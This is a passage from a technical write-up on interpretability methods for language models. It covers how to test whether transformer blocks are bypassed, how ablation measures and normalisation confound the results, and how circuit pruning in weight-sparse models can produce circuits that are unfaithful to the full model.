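Dense language models do use this mechanism. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron with large output weights that have almost no direct effect on the next-token scores. Increasing its activation greatly increased the denominator in the final LayerNorm, which made the predictions less certain but hardly changed the ranking of the tokens.

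*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) shows that such neurons in GPT-2 write almost exclusively to about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream, which the unembedding maps to nearly zero. An unread channel in a sparse model would be the simplest case of this kind of direction.

Two later experiments support the explanation. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) removed such directions from a model's activations and found that the uncertainty of its predictions changed less when the RMSNorm denominator was held fixed. Some directions had almost no effect in either case, so an unread direction does not always serve this purpose. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found the same neurons in versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, where they can no longer act through the denominator.

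It seems to be unknown whether weight-sparse models use unread channels in this way. Anyone deleting such a channel should first check how much it contributes to the root mean square.

### The limits of a test without data

If a weight's path norm is zero, no path of nonzero weights runs from the input through that weight to the output. The weight may still have an indirect effect, as the weights of neuron A2 do through RMSNorm. In Gao and colleagues' models, the limit on activations allows another indirect effect, because a neuron without output weights can displace one that has them. If the displaced neuron is active only because of its bias, the input can switch its seemingly constant contribution on and off. A block with no biases and R_B = 0 adds exactly zero regardless of these effects.

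A positive path norm, however, does not show that the model uses a block. Suppose two neurons have identical input weights, and their output weights to the same channel are 1 and −1. The path norm is positive because it ignores signs, but the two outputs always cancel. Weights can also be too small to matter, or a neuron may respond only to inputs that never occur.

In each model Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied, removing a single nonzero weight changed the cross-entropy by anything from less than 0.000001 nats to more than 0.001 nats, depending on the weight. They could not distinguish the smallest effects from measurement noise. One of the models they tested, by Gao and colleagues, is dense enough that almost every neuron should have both inputs and outputs. Many of its weights with negligible effects are therefore probably connected, and only running the model on text can distinguish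 them from the useful ones.

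## Measuring how much a connected block contributes

Let b = B(N(h)) be the update that a connected block adds to the stream h when the model runs on text, so that h' = h + b. There are three common measures of what the block contributes, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

- The update size is ‖b‖/‖h‖, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.
- The direction change is 1 − (h·h')/(‖h‖·‖h'‖), or one minus the cosine similarity of the stream before and after the block. It is 0 if the stream keeps its direction and 1 if it turns by a right angle.
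- The ablation effect is the rise in cross-entropy when one ablates the block, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Σ_t p(t)·log(p(t)/q(t)). Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the original and the ablated model give to token t.

All three are normally averages over many tokens. The average change in cross-entropy can be close to zero when an ablation helps on some tokens and hurts on others. The KL divergence is a safer measure of the ablation effect because it is never negative, so the effects on different tokens cannot cancel.

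The direction change makes updates look smaller than they are. An update at right angles to the stream, with r times the stream's length, gives a direction change of 1 − 1/√(1 + r²), or about r²/2 when r is small. *FoldGPT* (2024) reports that the cosine similarity across most middle layers of several language models is above 0.9, and concludes that these layers play a minimal role. But a right-angled update almost half as long as the stream gives a similarity of 0.9.

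An example shows how far the measures can disagree. Suppose that the stream (10, 10, 10, 0) reaches the last block of a model with two possible next tokens. The unembedding reads only channel 4, with a weight of 20 for the first token and 0 for the second. Without the block, both tokens have a probability of 50%. The table compares three possible updates:

| Update | Update size | Direction change | KL divergence when the block is removed |
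|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.39 nats |
| (10, 0, 0, 0) | 0.58 | 0.057 | 0 |
| (10, 10, 10, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Only the smallest update affects the output. It changes the one channel that the output depends on, raising the probability of the first token to 91%. The largest update doubles the stream, but the final RMSNorm cancels the doubling. *FinerCut* (2024) points out that angle-based measures miss such changes in length. A doubling earlier in the model would matter, because it would make every later update smaller relative to the stream.

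### Why late blocks make smaller updates

Under pre-norm, each block reads a normalised copy of the stream, so its output does not grow when the stream does. Suppose every block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. After n blocks the stream has length √n, so the next block has an update size of 1/√n and a direction change of about 1/(2n). After 16 blocks, the update size is 25% and the direction change is 3%. After 64 blocks, the number in a 32-layer model, they are 12.5% and 0.8%.

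*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) notes that a late block's output would need to be about √n times as long as the first block's to have as much influence. Training could achieve this with larger weights, but weight decay discourages them.

The growth of the stream also makes late blocks less sensitive to their input. When h is long, a small change in h changes N(h) less, so the block's output changes less too. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) derive bounds for this effect. They show that the variance of the stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If the growth is exponential, the gradient through the whole stack stays below a fixed limit however many layers there are. They take this to mean that very deep layers act almost as identities. The proof assumes that weights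 and activations are independent and normally distributed, which is not true of trained models. But they also measured how each layer's output in LLaMA2-7B responds to its input, and found that the later layers were closer to the identity.

Post-norm rescales the stream after every block, which prevents this growth. In BERT-Large, a post-norm model, removing late layers did more damage than removing early ones, the reverse of the pattern in pre-norm models. Sun and colleagues found the same contrast between two 130-million-parameter models trained identically except for normalisation. This is good evidence that the position of the normalisation is a cause of this difference.

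### Removing layers from dense models

Most studies of dense models remove whole transformer layers, two blocks at a time. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) ranked layers by direction change and deleted the lowest-scoring ones without further training. The table shows their results for a compressed version of the 32-layer Llama2-7B. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so its natural logarithm is the cross-entropy in nats. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

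| Layers removed | Perplexity | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.03 | 0 | 43.2 |
| 1 | 8.37 | 0.04 | 42.9 |
| 3 | 9.44 | 0.16 | 42.3 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 0.35 | 43.2 |
| 8 | 22.29 | 1.02 | 41.7 |
| 9 | 40.78 | 1.63 | 43.4 |

Nine layers seem dispensable judging by the MMLU score, but the perplexity shows that removing them seriously damages the model. Other tasks also show the damage. For example, removing about the same share of the parameters from the uncompressed model lowered its score for summarising news articles from 19.4 to 0.7.

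Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed consecutive layers and then trained the models briefly to repair the damage. They chose the group of layers for which the residual stream was most similar before and after. MMLU scores stayed almost flat, then fell suddenly to chance once they had removed about 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. But a multiple-choice score is a poor basis for calling a layer useless, because cross-entropy rose steadily from the first layers removed, and any removal harmed performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

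Late layers contribute little, except for the last one. Men and colleagues found that deleting the last layer of Llama2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Almost all of the increase came from the layer's MLP block. Removing only that block gave 12.35, while removing only the attention block gave 7.65. Testing whole layers can therefore miss a dispensable block if the other block in the layer is essential.

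### Small updates that matter

Late layers can be important despite their small updates. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* Update size fell sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, and almost none on the predictions for later tokens. But it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction.

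Similarity scores are also high because each stream contains the updates from earlier layers. The streams after layers 20 and 21 share the embedding and the first 20 updates, so they resemble each other even if layer 21 does something entirely new. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, summarise the similarity between all pairs of layers as an effective depth. For a model with L layers, it would be L if the streams were unrelated and 1 if they were all the same. If the updates are unrelated to each other and similar in size, the effective depth is 2L/(L + 1), which is always less than 2.

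Fifteen of the 16 language models they tested had an even lower effective depth, typically by 20–44%. They attribute most of the gap to updates that resemble each other, and warn against taking it as evidence that the layers go unused.

In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) tested how well similarity predicts the damage from removing a layer. In Qwen3-8B, a similarity score selected layer 7 as the most dispensable, but removing it raised perplexity by 9.6%. A test that swaps two layers and measures the resulting KL divergence in the model's output selected layer 17, and removing that layer raised perplexity by 2.5%.

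### A base rate for sparse models

Dense models also have weak blocks, so sparsity may not be the cause of a weak block in a sparse model. The comparison by Muhtar and colleagues is the most useful for judging how often dense models have them, because its models differ only in depth. They found no weak layers in the 12-layer model, three in the 16-layer model, nine in the 24-layer model and 14 in the 32-layer model.

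Their criterion is lenient, however, because it counts a layer as weak if its linear replacement raises the loss by no more than 10%. In the 32-layer model, which has a perplexity of 13.47, that is about 0.26 nats, six times the increase from removing the most dispensable layer in the Llama2-7B experiment. A layer can also count as weak while doing an important linear calculation. The 32-layer model still had the lowest perplexity of the four, so its extra depth helped somewhat.

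Other studies also find diminishing returns from depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, report that Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters use a roughly constant share of their layers, and that this share does not grow on harder problems. In the *LayerRoPE* (2026) experiments, pre-norm models stopped improving with depth after 256 layers and were worse at 512.

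It is less clear how to prevent this. Sun and colleagues propose dividing the normalisation output in layer l by √l, and report lower losses. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) finds that this scaling shifts computation to earlier layers without improving the use of later ones.

If the trend in Muhtar and colleagues' results continues below 12 layers, several weak layers in one of Gao and colleagues' eight-layer models would be evidence that sparse training weakened them. The best control would be a dense model of the same depth trained on the same Python code, with attention and MLP blocks compared separately.

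### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The effect of ablating a block depends on what replaces its output. The output is the sum of its average over many inputs and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, mean ablation removes only the varying part, and resample ablation replaces the varying part with the one from another input.

Suppose a block adds 10 to one channel on every input and does nothing else. Zero ablation lowers that channel by 10, which may do a lot of damage and make the block seem important. Mean ablation and resample ablation change nothing, which is the right result when measuring whether the block passes on information.

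Now suppose that the block adds 9 on half of the inputs and 11 on the other half. Zero ablation shifts the channel by 9 or 11, and mean ablation always by 1. Resample ablation shifts it by 2 half of the time and otherwise not at all. In general, if the varying part has variance V and the average has length m, the mean squared shift is

- m² + V for zero ablation
- V for mean ablation
- 2V for resample ablation.

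Zero ablation therefore exaggerates the role of any block with a large average output. Mean ablation makes the smallest change, but it can produce a value that never occurs in the intact model, such as 10 in this example, and later blocks may respond to it in unusual ways. Resample ablation uses only real outputs, but it requires several replacements for each input because any single one may be similar to the original or very different from it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 replacement prompts for each ablation and still found large differences between them.

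The normalisation adds a further complication. Ablating a component usually shortens the stream, and the final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, express the resulting change in the score of the correct token as

Δscore = (S/S' − 1)·score + (S/S')·Δdirect

where S and S' are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and Δdirect is the change that the missing output would cause if the factor stayed the same. For example, suppose that the correct token has a score of 10 and that a head contributes 0.5 of it. If S/S' is 1.02, the score falls by only 0.31. If S/S' is 1.06, it rises by 0.07, and removing a useful head seems to improve the model.

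Rushing and Nanda compared the three ablations on one attention head of the small language model Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head contributed most. The normalisation factor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the correct token even though the head had been supporting that token. They note that zero ablation does not always have such a strong effect. Their comparison covers single heads, whose outputs are much smaller than those of whole blocks.

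Mean ablation is the best default for deciding whether a block is bypassed, with resample ablation as a check. Zero ablation instead tests whether one can delete the block without adding its average output to a bias elsewhere.

### Compensation by later blocks

An ablation can have little effect because later blocks change their own outputs in response. McGrath and colleagues showed this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They compared the total and direct effects of ablating each attention or MLP block. The total effect is the change in the score of the model's preferred token when everything after the block can change in response. The direct effect is the change in that score when all later outputs are held at their original values.

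If later blocks only built on earlier ones, the total effect should usually be at least as large as the direct effect. In most layers it was smaller. After an ablation in the middle of the model, later blocks restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this recovery came from a later attention block that increased its own contribution. The rest came from MLP blocks that normally reduce the score of the preferred token, and reduced it less when the score was already lower.

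For example, suppose one block adds 2 to a token's score, which causes a later block to subtract 1.4. Ablating the first block removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.6.

Rushing and Nanda found that this also happens on ordinary text. When they ablated single attention heads in several models, the models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers. The compensation varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the effect that ablation had removed. They estimate that the change in the normalisation factor may account for about 30% of the compensation, so even heads in the last layer can appear to have a backup.

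Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern without ablating anything. In five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's update. The cosine similarity between the updates of neighbouring layers was about −0.2 on average, while the updates of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or similar. When they changed the strength of one layer's update, the next layer's correction changed to match. The size of a layer's update can therefore overstate its contribution, because the next layer may remove part of that update.

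The pattern was absent from GPT-2, whose design Gao and colleagues follow, and from Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may explain these exceptions. Whether weight-sparse models have the pattern is an open question.

The remedy is to measure the direct effect as well. If b is the block's original output, b̃ its replacement and σ the original normalisation factor, the direct effect on the next-token scores is

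W_U·(b̃ − b)/σ

with the scaling factors of the final normalisation multiplied into W_U. This misses anything the block does through later blocks, so one should also check how much their updates change. Csordás and colleagues calculate this for each later layer as

‖u − ū‖/‖u‖

where u is the layer's update in the normal run and ū its update when the model skips the earlier layer. If the total effect is small but either of the other two is large, one may be able to delete the block safely, but it would be wrong to say that the intact model does not use it.

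### Redundant blocks

Two blocks that do the same job can each look useless, even if nothing in the model responds to the loss of one. Suppose that two blocks each add 5 to the score of the correct token and that its only rival has a score of 0:

| Blocks present | Probability of the correct token | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 99.995% | 0.00005 |
| One | 99.3% | 0.0067 |
| Neither | 50% | 0.693 |

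With a tolerance of 0.01 nats, each block appears dispensable when removed alone. Removing both increases the loss about 100 times as much as removing one, because either block alone is enough to bring the probability close to 100%.

In Men and colleagues' tests on the last layer of Llama2-7B, removing the attention block raised the cross-entropy by 0.007 nats when the MLP block was present and by 0.079 nats when the MLP block had already been removed. The experiment used only 100 texts, but the much larger increase without the MLP block suggests that the MLP block can perform much of the attention block's function or compensate for its absence.

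The results for removing more layers fit the same explanation. The first removal increased the loss by 0.04 nats, and the ninth increased it by 0.60. This evidence is weaker because the method removes the lowest-scoring layers first, so the ninth layer removed may have been more important from the start.

Such redundancy may be common in deep models. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth. It suggests this happens because many layers do similar work and their errors partly average out. If so, removing any one of these layers would have little effect on a model's performance, but removing all of them would harm it.

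The remedy is to ablate the candidates together. A model with 16 blocks has only 120 pairs, so one can test every pair. For larger groups, one can remove the least useful block, measure the remaining ones again in the reduced model, and repeat until the total damage reaches the tolerance. This finds a removable set of blocks, but not the only one, because when two blocks are redundant with each other, the order of removal determines which one remains.

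### Blocks that matter only on rare inputs

Average loss can hide a block with a rare but essential function. If ablating a block raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in 10,000 and has no other effect, the average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats.

Garcia tested GPT-2 Medium on 100 varied prompts after replacing one layer's weights with those of its neighbour. For the most interchangeable pair, the KL divergence averaged 0.036 nats but reached 0.25 nats on the worst prompt. For another pair, it averaged 0.042 nats and reached 1.00. The highest values came from prompts with unusual tokens. These are substitutions rather than ablations, but in both cases an average can hide large effects on individual prompts.

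Csordás and colleagues take the maximum over tokens and prompts when they measure how skipping a layer affects later ones. A maximum catches rare effects, but it is sensitive to single unusual tokens. It also grows with the amount of text, so one must state how much was used. A practical alternative is to report how many tokens exceed a fixed KL divergence and to read the worst cases.

The amount of text tested limits what one can rule out. If none of n independent passages shows an effect above the threshold, one can be 95% confident that the fraction of all such passages that would show one is below about 3/n. If 10,000 passages show no such effect, the block could still have one in up to about 0.03% of passages. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so n should be the number of passages rather than tokens.

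Random text is also an inefficient way to find rare functions, so the prompts for a model trained on Python should include deeply nested lists, long strings, unusual imports and other structures that a specialised block might handle. Only a path-norm test can show that a block has no effect on any possible input, and it can do so only for blocks that the weights disconnect.

### Ablating single weights

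Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that single-weight effects covered about four orders of magnitude, down to a noise limit of one millionth of a nat, in their two dense models as well as their two sparse ones. But the sparse models had many more weights with effects above 0.0001 nats.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then asked whether a short description could predict when each weight matters. They gave a language model the contexts that ablating the weight affected most, and it wrote candidate rules as small Python functions, such as one that checks whether the current token is a digit. A rule counts as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers no more than 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all tokens.

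A weight counted as robustly interpretable if its average score over ten new samples of text reliably passed this test:

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract on the same work, gives ranges that match the middle column. The stricter test lowers every figure but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. The percentages refer to a sample of the nonzero MLP weights. A weight that fails the test may still be useful, because the rules can describe only nearby tokens, so they cannot express, for example, whether the text is inside an open string.

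These results cannot show that a whole block is bypassed. If each of the roughly 33,554 nonzero weights in an MLP block of the sparsest models had an effect just below the noise limit, and the effects added up, the block would still contribute 0.034 nats. Redundant weights could contribute more together than the sum of their single effects. Single-weight ablation is more useful for showing that a block is active, because one weight with a clear effect is enough.

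### A procedure for declaring a block bypassed

The following procedure tests a block in order of increasing effort. Its thresholds are suggestions for a small model and not established standards.

1. Run the path-norm tests on the weights. If they show that a block is structurally bypassed, record this and check whether the block adds a constant. The remaining steps are for connected blocks.
2. Choose the text before measuring anything. It should resemble the training data, and one half should be set aside for the final check. The training data of Gao and colleagues' models is not public, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code. The sparse model's cross-entropy was 2.34 nats on it and 3.70 on English children's stories, so it seems to be a reasonable substitute.
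3. Set the tolerance. One option is an average KL divergence of 0.001 nats, with no more than one token in 100,000 above 0.1 nats. The average is a thousand times the noise limit for single weights and about a fortieth of the cost of removing the most dispensable layer in the Llama2-7B experiment. It should also be small compared with what the blocks achieve together. If 16 blocks lower the loss by 1.5 nats relative to the bigram table alone, their average share is 0.09 nats, and the tolerance is about 1% of that.
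4. Measure each block's update size and direction change, and use them only to decide which blocks to examine first. Neither is a reason to skip the ablation of a block.
5. Replace each block's output with its average over the first half of the text. Record the change in cross-entropy, the average KL divergence and the number of tokens above the higher threshold. Repeat the test with resample ablation, using at least ten replacements for each input. A block remains a candidate only if it passes both.
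6. Measure the direct effect of each candidate and the changes in later updates. If either is large, describe the block as compensated and not as inactive.
7. Ablate all candidates together. If the damage exceeds the tolerance, start again from the full model and remove them one at a time, measuring the rest again after each removal.
8. Repeat the joint ablation on the second half of the text and on prompts written to trigger rare functions. Read the tokens with the largest KL divergence, and return a block to the model if they show a consistent function.
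9. Use zero ablation only if the aim is to delete the blocks outright. If they pass mean ablation but fail zero ablation, keep their average outputs as constants.
10. Report the result with its conditions. For example: "Mean ablation of the MLP block in layer 5 gives an average KL divergence of 0.0004 nats on 10,000 passages of CodeParrot, with the attention block in layer 6 also ablated."

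## Reading circuits from models with bypassed blocks

A circuit diagram normally shows only the blocks that take part in one task. A missing block may be one that the whole model ignores, or one that other tasks need and this task does not. Only tests outside the task can tell the two apart:

| Test | Block that the whole model ignores | Block that this task does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the block on the task's prompts | loss hardly changes | loss hardly changes |
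| Ablate it on general text | loss hardly changes | loss rises |
| Look for it in other tasks' circuits | absent | often present |

### The quote-closing circuit

In Python code, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must also close with one. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. With layers counted from zero, it works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the MLP block of layer 0 respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
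2. The neurons write to the residual stream, which carries both signals to layer 10.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as a key and the second as a value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the last token. This raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The diagram omits every block in layers 1 to 9. Gao and colleagues call these layers irrelevant, but that applies only to the task of closing strings. The model may need them for almost everything else it does.

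The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons, key channel and value channel to the rest of the network. Some of the other 32 probably serve other tasks, and some may lead nowhere, which a path-norm test could show. Treating the query as constant is a slight simplification. Fixing it at one value on all training text raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero.

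A block missing from one circuit's diagram can look unused even if the model uses it for another task. In a newer model, the diagram of the circuit that counts brackets doesn't include the attention block of layer 6, but the circuit that tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string uses that block. In this second circuit, a head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the token where the variable gets its first value. A head in layer 6 later uses the name to find that token and retrieve the type.

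Gao and colleagues released the pruned circuits with the models, so anyone can look for blocks that appear in none of the circuits. These would be good candidates for bypassing. But all 20 of their tasks are simple choices between two completions, so the blocks could still matter on other text.

### How circuit pruning works

The pruning method leaves the model's weights alone and looks for the smallest set of nodes that can perform the task:

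1. It puts a gate on every node, with a trainable number between −1 and 1. The gate is open if the number is positive. Each gate has the same setting for all prompts and tokens.
2. An open gate passes the node's activation on unchanged. A closed gate replaces it with the node's average over the training text, which is mean ablation.
3. Training adjusts the gates to minimise the task loss plus a small cost for each open gate. A gate that is either open or closed has no useful gradient, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.
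4. A search then finds the number of open gates at which the task loss is 0.15 nats. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token.
5. A final step rescales and shifts the model's output scores, because pruned models are often badly calibrated. Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this step is justified in general.

An automatic search for good settings repeats the process 256 times for each model and task.

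When pruning closes all the gates on a block's output, the block still adds its average output to the residual stream at every token. A block outside the circuit therefore acts as a constant. The quote circuit consists of a few working parts and many such constants, and it might not work if someone rebuilt it without them.

### What circuit size measures

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on general text. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, averaged over the tasks.

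No one seems to have measured how bypassed blocks and disconnected edges affect this ratio. The following effects are inferences from how the method counts:

- Bypassed blocks make a circuit look like a smaller share of the model. If eight of 16 blocks were bypassed, a circuit running through two blocks would use a quarter of the working blocks instead of an eighth.
- A model with fewer working blocks also has fewer places to repeat or refine a computation, which could make its circuits smaller. Part of the difference would then come from depth and not from sparser connections. A dense model with the same number of working blocks would be a better comparison.
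- Disconnected edges make sparse circuits look larger. If pruning keeps a neuron that has inputs but no outputs, its input edges count although they cannot affect the answer. Dense models have almost no such edges, so the true ratio would be above 16.
- Superfluous nodes have the opposite effect. In a dense circuit that keeps 20 reads and 20 writes in an MLP block, one unnecessary neuron adds 40 edges. In a sparse circuit it may add only two or three. Gao and colleagues report that their method leaves some unnecessary nodes in place.

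*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts a unit's edges only if the unit has at least one input edge and one output edge. This rule would remove some of the disconnected edges, but it misses longer dead ends, such as a neuron that writes to a channel nothing reads. A path-norm test on the finished circuit would be more thorough.

Counting edges can also make a sparse model look simpler just because it has fewer weights. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned image-recognition transformers after training and extracted circuits for 100 kinds of object. Pruning removed weights throughout the model, so the circuits at 70% and 90% sparsity contained about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, as the dense model's circuits. But they contained slightly more nodes, 15.6% to 15.9% of the total compared with 15.0%.

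Models trained with sparse weights may be different. Drori's 2026 replication of the sparse-training results measured circuit size by counting nodes, and in two of its three tasks the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at a given loss. In the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The advantage of sparse training therefore probably doesn't come only from counting edges. Zhang suggests that a model trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them, whereas later pruning removes weights from a computation that developed with dense ones.

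### Blocks removed from the bracket circuit by hand

In the bracket-counting circuit described earlier, a head in layer 2 writes the nesting depth to channel 1249. A head in layer 4 reads it and writes to channel 1079 if the list is nested. The published drawing has only seven nodes and four edges. To make it this simple, Gao and colleagues also removed by hand the attention block of layer 3 and the MLP block of layer 7, which is the last block in the model.

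The layer 3 attention block also writes to channel 1249, and its output rises and falls with that of layer 2. One of its heads repeats the layer 2 computation, and another copies the result. Gao and colleagues removed the block and scaled up the output of layer 2 to compensate.

The last MLP block uses channel 1079 to calculate the answer. Removing the block lowers performance on the task, but scaling up the layer 4 output to channel 1079 restores it.

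To check that these parts were redundant, they replaced each part's output in the full model with a linear function. For layer 3, this was a function of the layer 2 output to the same channel. The table shows the rise in loss on general text, in nats per token:

| Part | Zero ablation | Linear replacement | Share of the damage that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 attention, output to channel 1249 | 0.004 | 0.0007 | 18% |
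| Layer 7 MLP | 0.000269 | 0.000058 | 22% |

The layer 3 attention block is not bypassed in the full model, since its output to a single channel lowers the loss by 0.004 nats per token. The result for the MLP block is harder to interpret because the paper does not make clear whether the figures cover the whole block or only its outputs in this circuit.

Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling is powerful and can hide superposition. Suppose two nodes are both 1 in nested lists and 0 in flat ones, but the second is also 1 inside function calls. On prompts about lists, you can delete the second node and double the first without any effect, but doing so would change the model's predictions about function calls in other text. They think the redundancy is probably harmless in this case, and the linear replacements support that, though about a fifth of the damage remains.

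The drawing also makes the computation look easier to trace than it is. The six channels it shows have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons it leaves out have another 1,217.

### Circuits that differ from the full model

A circuit can be small, readable and accurate and still not be what the model uses. Drori showed this with sparse models trained on children's stories. The pruning method was nearly the same as that of Gao and colleagues, except that closed gates gave zero instead of the average, because this usually produced smaller circuits. The three tasks were:

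- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names
- ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

The circuits looked interpretable, but they differed from the full models in several ways.

Pruning found a circuit for a task the model had no reason to have learned. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy. The nonsense task was harder than the real pronoun task, which needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. But a method that finds only existing computations should have failed at the nonsense task.

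Some circuits lacked an important part of the original computation. In the full model, one head used in the pronoun task attended strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit for this task had no query or key nodes, so the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the head's value nodes responded strongly to names and very little to other words. The diagram therefore gives the impression that the model doesn't need to find the name, although the full model does use this head to find it.

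The same circuit includes the constant layer 1 MLP outputs mentioned earlier, which count towards its size like any other node.

Other nodes changed meaning after pruning. One was negative for female names in the pruned model but positive for male names in the original. In the pruned model, an attention output depended on the gender of the first name and a third node separated questions from statements, but neither did so in the original. In all three cases, labels based on the pruned model's activations would be wrong for the original.

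The circuits also often failed to generalise as the model did. In the training prompts for the two-name task, one person was always male and the other female. Matching the first name's gender and choosing the opposite of the second name's gender both give the right answer on such prompts, but the second rule is always wrong when both people have the same gender.

The full model was right about 81% of the time on same-gender prompts, so it could not have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct word a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts. Runs with the same settings could therefore produce circuits that followed opposite rules.

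A circuit is therefore unreliable evidence about bypassed blocks. A block that is missing or constant in the circuit may be essential to the full model, and a block that is present may do something different there.

Drori also tried to measure faithfulness directly by checking how many of the 20 nodes with the largest ablation effects were in each circuit. All the circuits did poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most tokens and had no clear meaning. Drori suspects that they mainly keep activations in their usual range, much as a constant would, and does not consider the measure reliable.

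Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. It is not yet known whether sparse models still have smaller circuits when the method finds only faithful ones.

### Normalisation as a confound

Part of the problem is that closing most of the gates shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then amplifies whatever is left, as it does when one ablates a single head.

Suppose a stream has 100 channels and only one of them affects the answer. In the full model, ten nodes each add 1 to that channel, and every other channel has a value of 10 or −10. The root mean square is 10, so the normalised value of the channel that matters is 10/10 = 1. Pruning then removes nine of the ten nodes and sets all the other channels to zero:

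| Model | Value before normalisation | Root mean square | Value after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Pruned | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Pruned, with the original root mean square | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The remaining node supplies only a tenth of the original signal, but normalisation makes the result ten times as large as before. The circuit therefore seems more than sufficient, even though it omits 90% of the nodes that produced the signal.

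Drori measured the residual stream before the final normalisation and found that it was smaller in pruned models. To correct for this, Drori froze the normalisation by recording its factors in the full model and using them in the pruned one. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Freezing the normalisation had mixed effects on generalisation. With it frozen, circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels but worse in the model with 1,024. This may be partly chance, because Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and used them in all 100 runs. Freezing removes one way for a circuit to differ from the model, but clearly not all of them.

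Freezing the normalisation can also affect comparisons between models. When Zhang froze it for circuits trained on the correct labels, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points in the dense model and by 11.3 in a model with 90% sparsity. The dense model's circuits had benefited more from amplification, so allowing amplification would bias the comparison.

Exact freezing caused a new problem. Replacing nodes with their averages sometimes made the stream much larger than in the full model, and dividing by the original, smaller factor then gave numbers too large for the computer to handle. Nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes. Zhang therefore divided by

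max(s_full, s_pruned)

where s_full and s_pruned are the normalisation factors of the full and the pruned model. This prevents amplification without allowing the numbers to grow too large. With this limit, the pruned networks' circuits were slightly larger than those of the dense network. Without it they looked slightly smaller, though that difference was within the margin of error.

The same amplification affects estimates of a component's importance. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that ordinary gradients include this amplification, so they underestimate components whose removal the normalisation would partly compensate for. The paper treats the normalisation factor as a constant, as Ali and colleagues do.

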